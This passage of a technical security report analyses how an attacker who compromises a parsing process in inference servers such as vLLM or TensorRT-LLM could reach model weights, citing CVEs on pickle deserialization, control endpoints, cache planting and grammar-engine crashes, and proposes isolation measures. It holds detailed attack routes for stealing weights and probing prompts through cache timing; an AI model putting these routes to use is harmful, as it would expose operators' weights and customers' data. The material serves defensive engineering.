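A decoder can return an image as raw pixels with only a few numbers to describe them. Chromium likewise recommends that a sandboxed process convert a PNG to a plain bitmap and that the privileged process read only the bitmap.

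Suppose the decoder returns the receipt photo at 1,024 by 768 pixels, with three bytes per pixel. The receiving process would check it in this order:

1. Copy the reply into memory that the decoder can't change.
2. Check that the width and height are both above zero and within the operator's limits.
3. Multiply 1,024 by 768 by 3, using integers large enough that the result can't overflow.
4. Check that the reply contains exactly 2,359,296 bytes of pixels.
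5. If any check fails, reject the request and kill the decoder.

If the processes use shared memory, the receiving process has to copy the data before checking it. Otherwise a hijacked decoder could send valid dimensions and change them after the check. For the same reason, the Chromium project tells developers to copy messages in Protobuf, a common message format, out of shared memory before reading them.

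Token IDs are also easy to check. Each must be an integer within the model's vocabulary, and the number of image markers must match the number of images. Those checks would have stopped the out-of-range IDs and typed image markers that crashed parts of vLLM. For arrays of embeddings, the receiver must check both the number of dimensions and the size of each one.

An attacker who takes over the parser could still return false pixels or tokens. They would gain almost nothing by doing this to their own request, because they could have sent a different picture instead. It would matter if the same process handled other customers' requests, which is another reason to use each process only once.

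The tool-call parser, which handles the model's output, needs a similar separate process. Its reply goes to the customer or to a program that carries out the call, so the receiving process should check that the tool's name was in the original request and that the arguments match the tool's definition. A restricted parser would have kept the Qwen3-Coder flaw away from the weights, but the resulting call could still be unsafe to carry out, because an attacker could choose valid but harmful arguments.

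### How strong the boundary should be

An operator can apply these restrictions to an ordinary process or use a stronger boundary. An ordinary container is not much stronger than a restricted process, because both use the host's kernel directly.

A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is a program that handles most of a container's system calls itself and passes relatively few to the real kernel. A small virtual machine, such as one run by Amazon's Firecracker, has its own kernel and a few simulated devices. The table compares the attacks that could still reach the weights from inside each one.

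| Where the parser runs | Attack on the weights that remains possible |
|---|---|
| Restricted process on the engine's host | A flaw in the host's kernel that the permitted system calls can reach |
| Container with a user-space kernel | A flaw in the user-space kernel, then usually another in the host's kernel |
| Small virtual machine | A flaw in the virtual-machine software or the host's virtualisation code; data leaks through shared processor hardware |
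| Separate host | A flaw in the engine's network interface; stolen passwords or access to the management network |

All four leave the reply as a possible route for an attack, since the engine has to read it, and a virtual machine doesn't make a badly designed message format any safer.

The Pixel attacks show the difference between the first and third rows. Control of the kernel gave Project Zero control of the phone. In a virtual machine, the same kind of flaw would have given an attacker control of only the guest's kernel, and the attacker would have needed another flaw to reach the host. That advantage largely disappears if the operator gives the virtual machine direct access to a GPU.

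For most services, a restricted process would be a large improvement on vLLM's default. A company whose weights would interest a foreign government has good reason to use a virtual machine or a separate host. vLLM's render service already makes a separate host possible, but the operator would have to add the restrictions.

### Recommendations for AI companies

The best-known advice on protecting weights is a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, published by RAND, an American research institute. It defines five security levels, the highest meant to withstand the most capable governments. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct types of attack on weights.

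Later work has concentrated on Security Level 5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies and data centre operators, who are writing a standard for it. Current designs put every system that needs direct access to the weights, including inference systems, into separate enclaves where only tested and signed code may run. That rule would keep out an attacker's own program, but a signed image decoder can still contain a flaw. It would be safer to keep the decoder outside the enclave and send in only pixels and tokens.

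RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes dividing a data centre into strictly separate parts. These would communicate through formally verified protocols, which have been mathematically proved to have certain properties. The design also uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. If an operator placed a diode between the parsers and the engine, an intruder in a parser could send bad input but couldn't read anything back through that link. The engine's answers would have to leave by another path, which would also need protection.

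Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from iPhones and other Apple devices, uses sandboxing and code signing from Apple's operating systems. Apple designed it mainly to protect customers' data, even from Apple's own staff, rather than to keep weights secret.

These plans cover whole facilities and services. They support the general principle of separating parsers from the weights, but they do not give specifications for an image decoder or a tool-call parser. Chromium's guide for language models and llama.cpp's security policy give more direct advice.

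### When the sandbox is weaker than it looks

The main objection to isolation is that it adds components and settings that operators can get wrong, and that it may make them careless about flaws in the isolated code. Both problems occurred on the Pixel 9.

Android's published code includes a system-call filter for the media decoders, but the Pixel 9's Dolby decoder ran without one. Google Project Zero (2026) estimates that the filter would have added at least one person-month to the attack. Without it, the team needed about eight person-weeks to exploit the decoder and three weeks for a basic attack through the driver. BlastDoor had a similar gap in 2021, when its filter didn't yet block anything.

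The sandbox also affected how urgently companies treated the flaws. Android rated the Dolby flaw moderate because the decoder ran with limited privileges, but Samsung rated it critical. Google's Pixel team also rated the driver flaw moderate at first, partly because an ordinary app couldn't reach it directly. Each flaw seemed less serious because of a protection that the other one defeated. The Dolby flaw had been public for 82 days by the time Pixel owners received a fix. Android has since changed its policy and will rate flaws of that type critical.

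An inference server could easily go wrong in the same way. A deployment template might mount the model directory in every container, including the parser's. vLLM's maintainers might give decoder flaws a lower severity rating because a sandbox is available, even though many operators have never turned it on.

Defenders of isolation reply that operators can test for configuration errors. Before each release, a script can start the parser with its production settings and try to open a weight file, use the GPU, connect to another machine and make a forbidden system call. If any attempt succeeds, the release should not go ahead. Project Zero recommends running such checks regularly, ideally for every release. To guard against complacency, maintainers can rate a parser flaw by what an attacker could do if the sandbox failed.

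Even with the faulty sandbox on the Pixel 9, the attackers had to find a second flaw. Before Android 7.0, a decoder flaw alone would have given them access to the microphone and the internet connection.

The extra engineering work is a stronger objection. Chromium's developers admit that the Rule of 2 has kept some features from shipping. Chrome's network service still breaks the rule because it is a large C++ program that parses complicated data from untrusted sources. Splitting it into one process per website would make it safer but would greatly increase the number of processes Chrome needs. An inference server has far fewer parsers than a browser, and an operator who accepts only text and photos might comply by isolating only the image decoder.

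## Whether an attacker in the parsing process can reach the weights

An attacker who takes over the API server in vLLM's default set-up can very probably get the weights. The weights aren't in that process's memory, but the attacker can read the weight files on disk, use the server's storage credentials or call functions in the engine. Running the server and engine under separate user accounts or on separate machines closes most of these routes. But the engine still has to accept messages from the parsing process, and flaws in how engines read those messages have undone the separation several times.

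This section assumes the attacker can already run code in the API server, as the 2026 video flaw allowed. Red Hat calls the result of that flaw "full compromise of the affected system". None of the vLLM advisories counted earlier describes an attack that starts in the API server and ends with a copy of the weights, so the answer has to be inferred from what vLLM and the operating system permit each process to do.

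### Weight files and storage credentials

The attacker's simplest route to the weights is to read the weight files, because by default the API server can open any file that the workers can. This requires no second vulnerability and no knowledge of how vLLM runs a model.

Large weight files take time to steal, which gives some protection. Sending a 405-billion-parameter model (810 gigabytes) takes about 1.8 hours at one gigabit per second, and an operator who monitors outbound traffic has a fair chance of noticing. An 8-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, takes about two minutes to send at the same speed. An operator could delete the files once the workers have loaded them, but vLLM would then have to download them again at every restart.

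File permissions also limit what an attacker can read through flaws that don't give them control of the process. In one such flaw, described in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026), the MiMo-V2-Omni code let a request read any file that the vLLM process could read. The code expected an image or a recording, so it probably would not have returned a weight file.

If the weights come from private storage, the server needs a token or password to download them. Operators often supply it as an environment variable, a named setting that a process passes on to the processes it starts. An attacker in the API server can read that process's environment variables. Giving the token only to the workers doesn't help much, because Linux processes that run as the same user may be able to read each other's environment variables, according to vLLM's security guide.

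A stolen token can be worse than stolen files. The attacker can use it from another machine, so no large transfer leaves the inference server, and the token may give access to models that the company hasn't deployed on that server. A token that can read only one model and expires soon after the download would limit the damage. The guide also suggests keeping credentials in a secrets manager or a mounted file, but a mounted file helps only if the API server's user can't read it.

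After the LMDeploy attack, Sysdig recommended requiring a session token for requests to the cloud's credential service. This stops an attacker who can only make the server fetch a link, but an attacker who runs code on the server can request the token first. To protect the credentials from that attacker, the operator has to block the API server from reaching the credential service.

### Control of the workers' processes

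Linux can allow a process to read and change the memory of another process run by the same user, as a debugger does. If this is allowed, an attacker in the API server could take control of a worker and have it copy the weights out of GPU memory.

Some Linux distributions let a program debug only processes that it started, directly or indirectly. This rule may not protect the weights when vLLM runs a single API server, because that server's process normally starts the engine core, which starts the workers. A stricter setting that reserves debugging for administrators would help.

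vLLM's guide recommends a Linux option called `hidepid` to stop processes of one user from reading each other's environment. That option hides the processes of other users, so it can't separate two processes that run as the same user. The guide's other recommendation, to use different users or separate containers with different user IDs, is the effective one.

vLLM's cache directories offer a slower route. To start faster, vLLM stores compiled code and settings there, and it loads them later without checking that nobody has changed them. Some of the file formats can run code. An attacker who can write to the cache could therefore leave a file that a worker loads at the next start.

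The guide tells operators to give only the owner of the vLLM process access to the cache. This keeps out other users of the machine, but not an attacker in the API server, which runs as the owner. The workers need a cache that the API server's user can't write to. After an intrusion, the operator should also clear the cache before restarting, or the restart could let the attacker back in.

### Shared memory and the GPU

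vLLM can use shared memory to avoid copying large inputs between the API server and the engine core. vLLM's *Shared Memory IPC Caching* (2025) gives the example of a 1,024-by-3,072-pixel image that takes about 9 megabytes, in a model that accepts several images per request. This memory contains customers' media and no weights. An attacker could use it to see or alter other customers' images.

The queue between the engine core and the workers is more sensitive because it carries commands. The API server doesn't need to use that queue, but Linux controls access to shared memory mainly by user, so an attacker running under the same user account may be able to open it.

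All processes in a container normally have access to the same devices, including the GPU. The GPU keeps the memory of separate programs apart, so access to the device alone doesn't reveal the weights. But that access does let an attacker look for flaws in the GPU driver, as Project Zero did with the Pixel's video driver.

Until 2026 an operator could reasonably assume that vLLM's API server never used the GPU. The server can now decode video with NVIDIA's hardware decoder and pass the frames to the engine through GPU memory. According to vLLM's *gpu ipc memory*, each API server process then keeps its own decoder buffers and the state any program needs to use an NVIDIA GPU. One developer explained on GitHub that frames couldn't yet move between GPUs, so the developers' internal tests ran one container per GPU, each with its own copy of vLLM. The decoder and the model therefore shared a GPU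 in those tests.

A request could select this GPU decoder even on a server started with the software decoder. According to GitLab, such a server had set aside no GPU memory for video, so the decoder took memory that the model might need. vuln.today's *Vllm CVE-2025-46722* (2025) lists what appears to be the same flaw among related entries, with a fix in version 0.28.0. DeepStream, another GPU decoder, had a similar problem until version 0.27.0. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-78684* (2026), someone without an account could activate DeepStream through a request, and its code also skipped the pixel limit.

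These advisories describe resource exhaustion, and neither mentions the weights. But the flaws are more serious for isolation than their scores suggest, because a stranger could expose the GPU driver to a malicious video even after the operator had decided against it. If the API server had run in a container without a GPU, the request would have failed, so removing the device is a more reliable control than a setting inside vLLM.

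### Calls into the engine

An attacker in the API server can also use the engine's functions. vLLM's `/collective_rpc` web endpoint runs any engine method the caller names. vLLM's guide calls it "extremely dangerous", and vLLM offers it only in development mode.

Turning development mode off removes the web endpoint but not the function behind it. The guide mentions plug-ins that run in the API server and make the same call through the server's connection to the engine. An attacker who runs code in the API server can use that connection too. The methods called this way run in the processes that hold the weights, and some of them load or update a model, so the attacker may be able to reach the weights without finding a flaw in the worker.

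Other control functions can change the model itself. `/update_weights` replaces the weights while the server runs, which is useful in reinforcement learning, where a training program repeatedly improves a model and tests the new version. vLLM's API key doesn't protect this endpoint. The optional gRPC interface, which has no authentication, can also start weight updates that the operator has configured. An attacker who used these functions could change how the model answers every customer but would not get a copy of it.

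A short list of permitted requests, like the one in OpenSSH's monitor, would avoid this problem. The engine could accept only API server requests to generate text, cancel a request or report the engine's status. Weight updates would need a separate connection that the parsing process can't open. This would require changing vLLM's code, because the API server uses one engine client for both ordinary requests and control calls.

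Running the workers on a separate machine from the API server does not protect them from an attacker in the API server if both machines belong to the same Ray cluster. Ray is a framework for running Python programs across many computers, and vLLM can use it to run workers on several hosts. vLLM treats a Ray cluster as "a single trust domain", because anyone who can submit work to the cluster can run code on every machine in it. The attacker can therefore run code on the workers' hosts without exploiting another flaw.

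vLLM's newer Ray executor also copies environment variables from the process that starts the workers to all the remote ones. It leaves out a few worker-specific variables and any that the operator has listed. An operator might give a storage token to one machine on purpose and later find it on all of them. The guide includes a sample exclusion list with cloud and Hugging Face tokens, but it also concedes that excluding variables wouldn't create a real boundary inside a Ray cluster.

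### Messages that run code

The connection between two processes can cancel the benefit of separating them. If the receiving process unpickles data from the sending process, an attacker in the sending process can run code in the receiving one.

vLLM's first process split had this flaw. In version 0.6.0, according to GitLab, the engine read the API server's messages with cloudpickle, a variant of pickle. An attacker who had taken over the API server could therefore have entered the engine with a single message. Version 0.6.2 made the same mistake in the class that handles vLLM's message queues.

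In 2025 vLLM's developers disclosed similar flaws in connections between machines:

| Flaw | What the connection carried | Affected versions | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mooncake integration (CVE-2025-32444) | Attention state, between engines | 0.6.5 to before 0.8.5 | Fixed in 0.8.5 |
| PyNcclPipe (CVE-2025-47277) | Attention state, between engines | 0.6.5 to before 0.8.5, old V0 engine only | Restricted to a private network address |
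| Multi-host messaging (CVE-2025-30165) | Messages from the main host to the others | 0.5.2 to before 0.10.0, old V0 engine only | Not fixed in V0; V1 unaffected |

All three used pickle. The Mooncake sockets accepted connections on every network the machine belonged to, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025), which scores the flaw at 9.8 out of 10.

PyNcclPipe had the same exposure because PyTorch listened on every network, even when operators specified a private address. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) reports that PyTorch's developers considered this intentional, so vLLM's developers added a workaround that forced PyTorch to use the private address. OSV scores the flaw at 9.8, while Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) rates it moderate. Red Hat lists four conditions that must all hold for an attack to work, including an optional cache-transfer feature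 and a server connected to an untrusted network, and none of them holds by default in its products.

Red Hat's rating makes sense for an outside attacker. It is less reassuring if the attacker is already in the API server, because that process may have access to the private network. Restricting PyNcclPipe to a private address blocked connections from outside that network, but it didn't make messages from a compromised process inside the network safe to read.

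OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) describes CVE-2025-30165 as an "escalation point" for this kind of attacker, because someone who had compromised the main host could use it to take over the other hosts in the deployment. vLLM's developers decided not to fix the old V0 engine because the fix would have been fairly invasive, V0 was already off by default, and they expected few people to use it across several hosts.

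### What vLLM and TensorRT-LLM use now

vLLM's API server and engine core now exchange messages in MessagePack, a compact relative of JSON, as a code change on GitHub shows. MessagePack carries numbers, text, lists and raw bytes. A hostile message can still contain bad values or call a control function, but reading it doesn't run code that the sender supplied.

vLLM's 2025 code still uses pickle in places. A setting called `VLLM_ALLOW_INSECURE_SERIALIZATION`, off by default, lets the API server and engine core fall back to pickle for objects that MessagePack can't represent. If an operator turns it on, an attacker in the API server can again use pickle to run code in the engine core. The shared-memory queue between the engine core and the workers also uses pickle. That is safe only while the engine core alone can write commands to the queue, which is another reason to run the API server as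 a different user.

NVIDIA has kept more of its pickle code and tried to control who can use it. CVE-2025-23254 affected the Python executor in TensorRT-LLM, the component that passes requests to the workers. GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of flaws, lists every version before 0.18.2 as affected. An attacker needed local access to the server, but one already in the server's front-end process would have it.

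NVIDIA's fix was to authenticate the messages with HMAC, according to *ShadowMQ*, Oligo Security's account of the same mistake in several AI servers. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from each message, and the receiver rejects any message whose code doesn't match. A later change on GitHub generates a random 32-byte key and gives it to both the process that sends requests and the worker that receives them.

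HMAC blocks messages from anyone without the key, but an attacker in the sending process has the key and can sign a malicious message. Meta fixed a similar flaw in its Llama Stack software by replacing pickle with JSON. This is a better defence against this attacker because the receiver no longer runs code from the message.

NVIDIA also restricted what some messages can contain. In March 2026, yibinl-nvidia (2026), in *[TRTLLM-11176][fix] Security Issue Fix cherry pick* added a restricted version of pickle to TensorRT-LLM 1.2 for reading weight handles, which let one process open GPU memory that another has filled with weights. The restricted reader rebuilds only approved built-in Python types and objects from PyTorch's modules. This is much safer than ordinary pickle, but PyTorch is a large library, and most of its functions weren't designed to withstand hostile callers.

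INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes unsafe deserialization in TensorRT-LLM versions before 1.2, in the part that coordinates processes across machines. In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24233* (2026) listed a flaw in a restricted reader that TensorRT-LLM used for model weights. The flaw has a severity score of 8.4 and might let a local attacker run code.

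Another July entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-47472 Detail* (2026), describes a flaw in TensorRT-LLM's communication between processes. Exploiting it requires "local same-user access" and can again lead to code execution. An attacker who has taken over a parser usually already has that access. Four deserialization flaws in about 14 months suggest that restricting pickle is harder than replacing it. *CVE-2025-33255 CVE-2026-24142 NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM deserialization*, by the security company Corgea, recommends reviewing internal connections as carefully as code that handles web requests.

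### Trusting the parser's results

Replacing pickle stops messages from running code directly, but the engine can still go wrong if it uses a message's contents without checking them. The 2026 flaws in vLLM's render set-up and image cache, mentioned earlier, both arose this way.

When the render service prepares a photo, it produces an array for the model, a hash that identifies the photo, the photo's positions in the prompt, and a choice of internal processing code. The caller then passes these to the engine. According to GitLab, the engine accepted them all without checking that they belonged together.

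vLLM, for example, uses the hash as an identifier to find results it has already computed for the same photo. If customers can supply the identifier themselves, one customer's request may match another's cached photo. vLLM's guide warns that a caller who reuses someone else's media identifier can receive output based on that person's media. Hashes have also collided without tampering. Before version 0.9.0, vLLM computed them from an image's pixels without its dimensions, so a 30-by-100 image and a 100-by-30 image could have the same hash.

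If the render service signed its results, ordinary customers could not forge them, but an attacker who had taken over the service could still sign false results with its key. The engine therefore has to check array sizes, positions and identifiers itself, even if it knows who sent the results.

In the cache flaw, the API server's list of cached images stopped matching what the engine core held. According to vLLM's code documentation, both must update their caches in the same order so that the API server can determine what the engine core has cached without querying it.

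Suppose each cache has room for two images and contains A and B. A request arrives with image C, and the API server adds C to its list and drops A. If vLLM then rejects the request before the engine core sees it, the engine core still has A and B. When another request uses C, the API server sends only its hash. The engine core can't find C, so an internal check fails.

A customer could trigger this failure with ordinary requests, and an attacker in the API server could cause it at will by sending hashes for images that don't exist. The failure interrupts the service but doesn't give access to the weights. vuln.today lists what appears to be the same flaw, also fixed in 0.28.0. vLLM's newer cache code can drop an entry when the two sides disagree, and can check cache information that comes from outside before passing it to the engine. To withstand a hostile API server, the engine core would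 also need to reject only the request with the missing image and continue processing the others.

The same kind of mistake occurred in the opposite direction, where the derender service converted supposed engine output from customers to text without limiting its size. Before version 0.26.0 fixed this, a customer with an account could use it to consume processor time and memory, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71486* (2026). In a split deployment, the attack would have affected the derender service, which runs separately from the weights.

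### What an attacker gains without the weights

An attacker in the API server can read every prompt, photo, reply and customer API key that passes through it. If the operator runs four API servers and spreads requests evenly, one compromised server exposes about a quarter of the traffic. The attacker can also change replies. In the receipt example, a false exchange rate in the call to the currency tool would produce a wrong total that looked normal.

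Many operators run open-weight models that anyone can download. They mainly need to protect customers' data and the reliability of the answers. Keeping the parser away from the weights does little to protect either, but using a new parser process for each request does more.

An attacker who can send requests to the engine may learn something about prompts that went through other API servers. vLLM saves its computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way, so the second prompt gets its first token sooner. An attacker can time responses to test guesses about how someone else's prompt began. vLLM's guide cites research in which this worked almost perfectly with openings of only eight tokens.

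vLLM can prevent this by adding a secret value, called a salt, to the cache entries of each customer or organisation. Requests with different salts never share saved work. The salt isn't on by default, and one 2026 flaw dropped it after a model had called a tool. An attacker in the API server can also see the salts in the requests it handles, so the protection holds only for customers whose requests go through other servers.

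The attacker can also use the model without paying and without the API server's usual limits. With enough of the model's answers, the attacker could train another model to imitate it. This is slower than copying the files and usually gives an inferior model. An operator can make such imitation harder by counting requests and tokens at the engine as well as at the API server, because the attacker can falsify the API server's records.

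### Which deployments close which routes

The table compares vLLM's default container with two stricter deployments. "Separate users" means the parsers run as their own user on the engine's host, with their own cache directory and no access to the weight files, storage credentials or GPU. A single `vllm serve` command doesn't set this up, so the operator would have to start the parts separately. "Separate hosts" means vLLM's render service runs on a machine with no weight files, storage credentials or GPU, and a tokens-only engine runs on another.

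| Route to the weights | Default container | Separate users | Separate hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Storage credentials | Open if the server has any | Closed | Closed |
| Debugging the workers | Usually open | Closed | Closed |
| Files planted in the workers' cache | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Commands in shared memory | Open | Closed | Closed |
| GPU driver | Open | Closed | Closed |
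| Flaw in the host's kernel | Open | Open | Closed |
| Control calls to the engine | Open | Open | Closed if the network blocks them |
| Malicious tokens or arrays | Open | Open | Open |

Running the API server and the engine under separate user accounts blocks most of the easy routes to the weights with little overhead. Control calls remain the main weakness, because the API server needs its connection to the engine and file permissions can't restrict what it sends over that connection.

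With separate hosts, the render service doesn't need to contact the engine. It can return its results to the program that coordinates the request, which can pass them on. The operator can then block all traffic from the render service to the engine, so that an attacker there can't call control functions or query the model directly. The coordinating program should reach the engine through a proxy that allows only the endpoints for generating text and cancelling requests, because `/update_weights` and `/pause` work without an API key.

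Malicious tokens and arrays stay in the last row because a tokens-only engine still runs its own API server on the same machine as the weights. That server reads the request and rebuilds the image arrays. If an attacker found a flaw in that code, running the render service on a separate host would no longer help, and every route in the first column could be open again. The operator therefore needs to restrict the engine's API server too, or at least run it as a different user from the workers.

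## Why grammar engines are hard to move out of the engine

A media decoder finishes before the model starts, but a grammar engine has to run for every token of the reply. This is why even vLLM's tokens-only engine needs the customer's schema.

### Constrained decoding step by step

Before each new token, a language model gives every entry in its vocabulary a score. The server turns the scores into probabilities and picks one entry. In constrained decoding, the grammar engine first produces a mask, which marks the entries that could come next in a valid answer. The server then sets the scores of all other entries to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero.

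Suppose the schema for the receipt requires an object with one field, a whole number named "total". The server would enforce it like this:

1. **Compile.** The grammar engine turns the schema into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. One state might mean "the colon has appeared, so a digit must follow".
2. **Mask.** The engine finds the vocabulary entries that fit the current state. After the colon, "1", "10" and "103" fit, but "1e" doesn't.
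3. **Sample.** The server applies the mask and picks an entry, such as "10".
4. **Advance.** The engine moves the automaton past "10" and returns to step 2. Another digit or a closing brace could now follow.

Compilation normally happens once per schema, and the other steps repeat for every token. A simple pattern needs only a fixed set of states, but JSON objects can nest to any depth, so the engine must also track which brackets are still open.

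Testing more than 100,000 vocabulary entries one by one would take too long. The first version of XGrammar, a C++ library, does most of this work in advance. For each state, it sorts the vocabulary into tokens that always fit, tokens that never fit, and tokens whose fit depends on which brackets are open. During generation, it checks only the last group.

LLGuidance, a Rust library from Microsoft Research, arranges the vocabulary in a tree by shared prefixes. If "1e" doesn't fit the grammar, the library skips every token that starts with "1e". It builds its automaton as the reply reaches new states.

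### What compiling and masking cost

LLGuidance's developers report that it takes 2 milliseconds on average to start and about 50 microseconds per mask. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested LLGuidance and two generations of XGrammar on tool calls, where a reply switches between free text and structured arguments.

| Library and test | Compiling or starting | One mask |
|---|---|---|
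| LLGuidance, its developers' JSON schema test | 2 ms | 50 µs |
| LLGuidance 1.2.0, tool calls in OpenAI's Harmony format | Not given | About 250 µs |
| LLGuidance 1.2.0, tool calls in Llama's format | Not given | Over 1,000 µs |
| XGrammar 0.1.19, tool calls | Over 1,000 ms | Not given |
| XGrammar-2, tool calls | About 10 ms | Not given |
| XGrammar-2, about 11,000 JSON schemas | 5.4 ms | 126 µs |

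The developers of each library ran their own tests, so neither set of results is a neutral comparison. The workloads also differ. LLGuidance's developers acknowledge that masks take longer to compute for free text, which allows almost any token. That may explain part of the gap between their figure and the ones from Li and colleagues.

XGrammar-2 compiles faster partly because it postpones work. When Li and colleagues computed every mask in advance, preparing a schema took almost 5 seconds on average and each later mask took 46 microseconds. Computing masks only when a reply needed them cut preparation to 612 milliseconds but increased the time per mask to 722 microseconds. Reusing parts of earlier grammars and simplifying repeated elements then reduced both times to the figures in the table. Newer grammar engines therefore do some compiling during generation, which makes compiling and masking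 harder to separate.

### Where each stage runs

Both stages run in the same process, which is the engine core in vLLM, the scheduler in SGLang and probably the GPU worker in TensorRT-LLM. vLLM compiles grammars on a pool of threads, with about one thread for every two processor cores. It then computes the masks for each batch and sends them to the GPU workers as a plain array.

A vLLM server with several GPUs already sends masks across a process boundary at every step, so the overhead of sending them can't be what keeps grammar engines close to the model.

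### The size of a mask

A mask needs one bit per vocabulary entry, and vLLM's worker code packs these bits into 32-bit integers. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 entries needs 4,008 integers, or about 16 kilobytes. For 256 simultaneous requests for structured answers, the masks take about 4.1 megabytes per step.

Copying 4.1 megabytes within a server's memory takes 0.4 milliseconds at 10 gigabytes per second, a modest speed for such a copy. Moving the data to the GPU at 25 gigabytes per second adds less than 0.2 milliseconds.

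A decoding step usually takes much longer than copying masks within memory. In tests by Li and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU produced 96 tokens per second for a single request, or about 10 milliseconds per token. With 128 requests at once, it produced 1,938 tokens per second in total, or 66 milliseconds per step, including time spent on prompts. Copying 256 masks would take only about 4% of even a 10-millisecond step.

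Computing the masks takes longer than copying them. At 50 microseconds each, 256 masks would take 12.8 milliseconds on one core. When a batch has more than 128 constrained requests, vLLM divides them into groups of 16 and uses up to eight threads. Eight threads would compute the 256 masks in 1.6 milliseconds if they didn't slow each other down.

Most of that time does not have to delay the reply. A mask depends on the tokens already chosen, not on the scores the GPU is computing, so the CPU can compute the next mask while the GPU runs the model. The server needs the mask only when it picks the token. *XGrammar* (2024) describes this overlap, and LLGuidance's developers estimate that it leaves between 0.1 and 10 milliseconds for each mask. With XGrammar-2, the whole system ran within 6% of its unconstrained speed.

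The overlap works less well with speculative decoding, in which a server drafts several tokens with little compute and the main model checks them all in one step. With three drafted tokens, each request needs four masks, so 256 requests need 1,024 masks, or 16.4 megabytes. vLLM's multi-threaded code doesn't cover this case, so the engine core would compute the masks one after another, which would take about 51 milliseconds at LLGuidance's average speed.

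vLLM also waits for every mask in a batch before it sends any of them. A customer whose schema produces slow masks can therefore delay the other customers in the batch, even if the schema compiled quickly.

### Schemas that stall or crash the server

All the published vLLM flaws involving schemas and patterns threaten availability. In the simplest, a pattern takes exponential time to compile. To build an automaton from a pattern, a library may need a separate state for every combination of places in the pattern that the text could have reached, and twenty places allow about a million combinations.

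Red Hat (2026) reports that a single request with such a pattern could hang a vLLM worker indefinitely. The Outlines library rejected patterns with certain unsupported features but didn't estimate how complex the rest were. vLLM 0.24.0 added a time limit for XGrammar and Outlines.

Long grammars caused a similar problem in XGrammar 0.1.23. That version introduced an optimizer that was very slow on grammars of more than 100,000 characters, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-58446* (2025). The next version fixed the problem.

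XGrammar also saved every compiled grammar in memory, in case another request used the same one. NVD's *CVE-2025-32381 Detail* explains that this cache had no size limit before version 0.1.18. OSV's *vLLM vulnerable to Denial of Service by abusing xgrammar cache* describes how a customer can attack vLLM by sending a stream of very short requests, each with a different schema, until the host runs out of memory. Outlines had the same problem with its cache on disk, which vLLM turned on by default.

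Malformed schemas crashed vLLM in several ways in 2025. In one case, a background thread failed to compile a customer's invalid JSON schema. The error log in OSV's *GHSA-6qc9-v4r8-22xg* shows that when the scheduler checked whether the grammar was ready, the check raised the thread's error again in the engine core's main loop. This stopped the server for all customers.

Invalid regex patterns could also crash the server, according to OSV's *vLLM allows clients to crash the openai server with invalid regex* (2025). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2023* describes a crash caused by a tool definition. One of the tool's arguments had an unknown type, which made XGrammar's C++ converter raise an uncaught error, and the worker stayed down until someone restarted it.

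vLLM's developers disclosed three more errors of this kind in a single 2026 advisory. GitLab describes three places in the structured-output code where an ordinary request could raise an error that escaped into the engine core's loop. The engine then declared itself dead, which ended the service for all its users. The server should have returned an error to one customer and continued.

Valid schemas can also fail during generation. *tool_choice*, a user report on Hugging Face, describes XGrammar crashing on vLLM 0.24.0 when requests required GLM-5.2 to call a tool. With four more complex tools and no length limit, a request ran until the client gave up. The user suspected that the tool-call grammar was blocking a special reasoning token that the model would otherwise have produced. Checking the schema in advance would not have caught the problem, because it depended on the model's behavior.

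### Memory-safety flaws

The grammar engine flaws most relevant to the weights are those in C and C++ code, where a memory error might let an attacker run code. Several have caused segmentation faults, in which the operating system kills a program for accessing memory it isn't allowed to use. The published flaws of this kind appear to cause only crashes.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-57809* describes a recursive grammar that made an XGrammar function call itself until it ran out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. Red Hat scores the flaw at 7.5 out of 10 for loss of availability, with no impact on the confidentiality or integrity of data. Deeply nested grammars caused another segmentation fault, which XGrammar 0.1.32 fixed. OSV's *CVE-2026-25048* (2026) scores that flaw at 8.7, also only for loss of availability.

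VulDB's *llama.cpp commit 55abc39 Stack-based Buffer Overflow*, the original report of a flaw in llama.cpp's grammar code, describes nested repetition that made a function call itself until the stack ran out and the program crashed. The report gives no sign that an attacker could choose what went into memory. The flaw was therefore less dangerous than it sounds in Red Hat's *Bug 2437911 (CVE-2026-2069)* (2026), which describes it as a "stack-based buffer overflow", a term that normally suggests a risk of code execution.

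llama.cpp's converter from JSON schemas to grammars had its own uncontrolled recursion. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-17501* rates it at 5.3 and says that a remote attacker could trigger it. The developers had not yet accepted a fix when the entry appeared.

None of these entries describes an attacker running code or reading memory through a grammar library. That is reassuring, though far fewer people have examined these libraries than FFmpeg or Pillow. An exploitable memory error in XGrammar or llama.cpp's grammar code would be most serious on servers where that code shares a process with the weights.

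### Compiling in a separate process

An operator could compile schemas in a restricted process and pass the finished grammar to the engine. The engine would never receive the customer's schema. A pattern that took exponential time, or a cache that grew too large, would overload only the restricted process, which the operating system could kill.

The engine would then have to read the compiled grammar, and attackers could target that format. A compiled grammar is a network of states and rules that refer to each other by number, possibly with precomputed masks. An attacker who took over the compiler could send a state number that doesn't exist, and C++ code that used the number without checking it might read or write outside the grammar's memory. The engine would have to check every reference, the length of every mask and the depth of nesting. It would also have to reject rules that refer to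 each other in a loop without consuming any text, since these can cause endless recursion.

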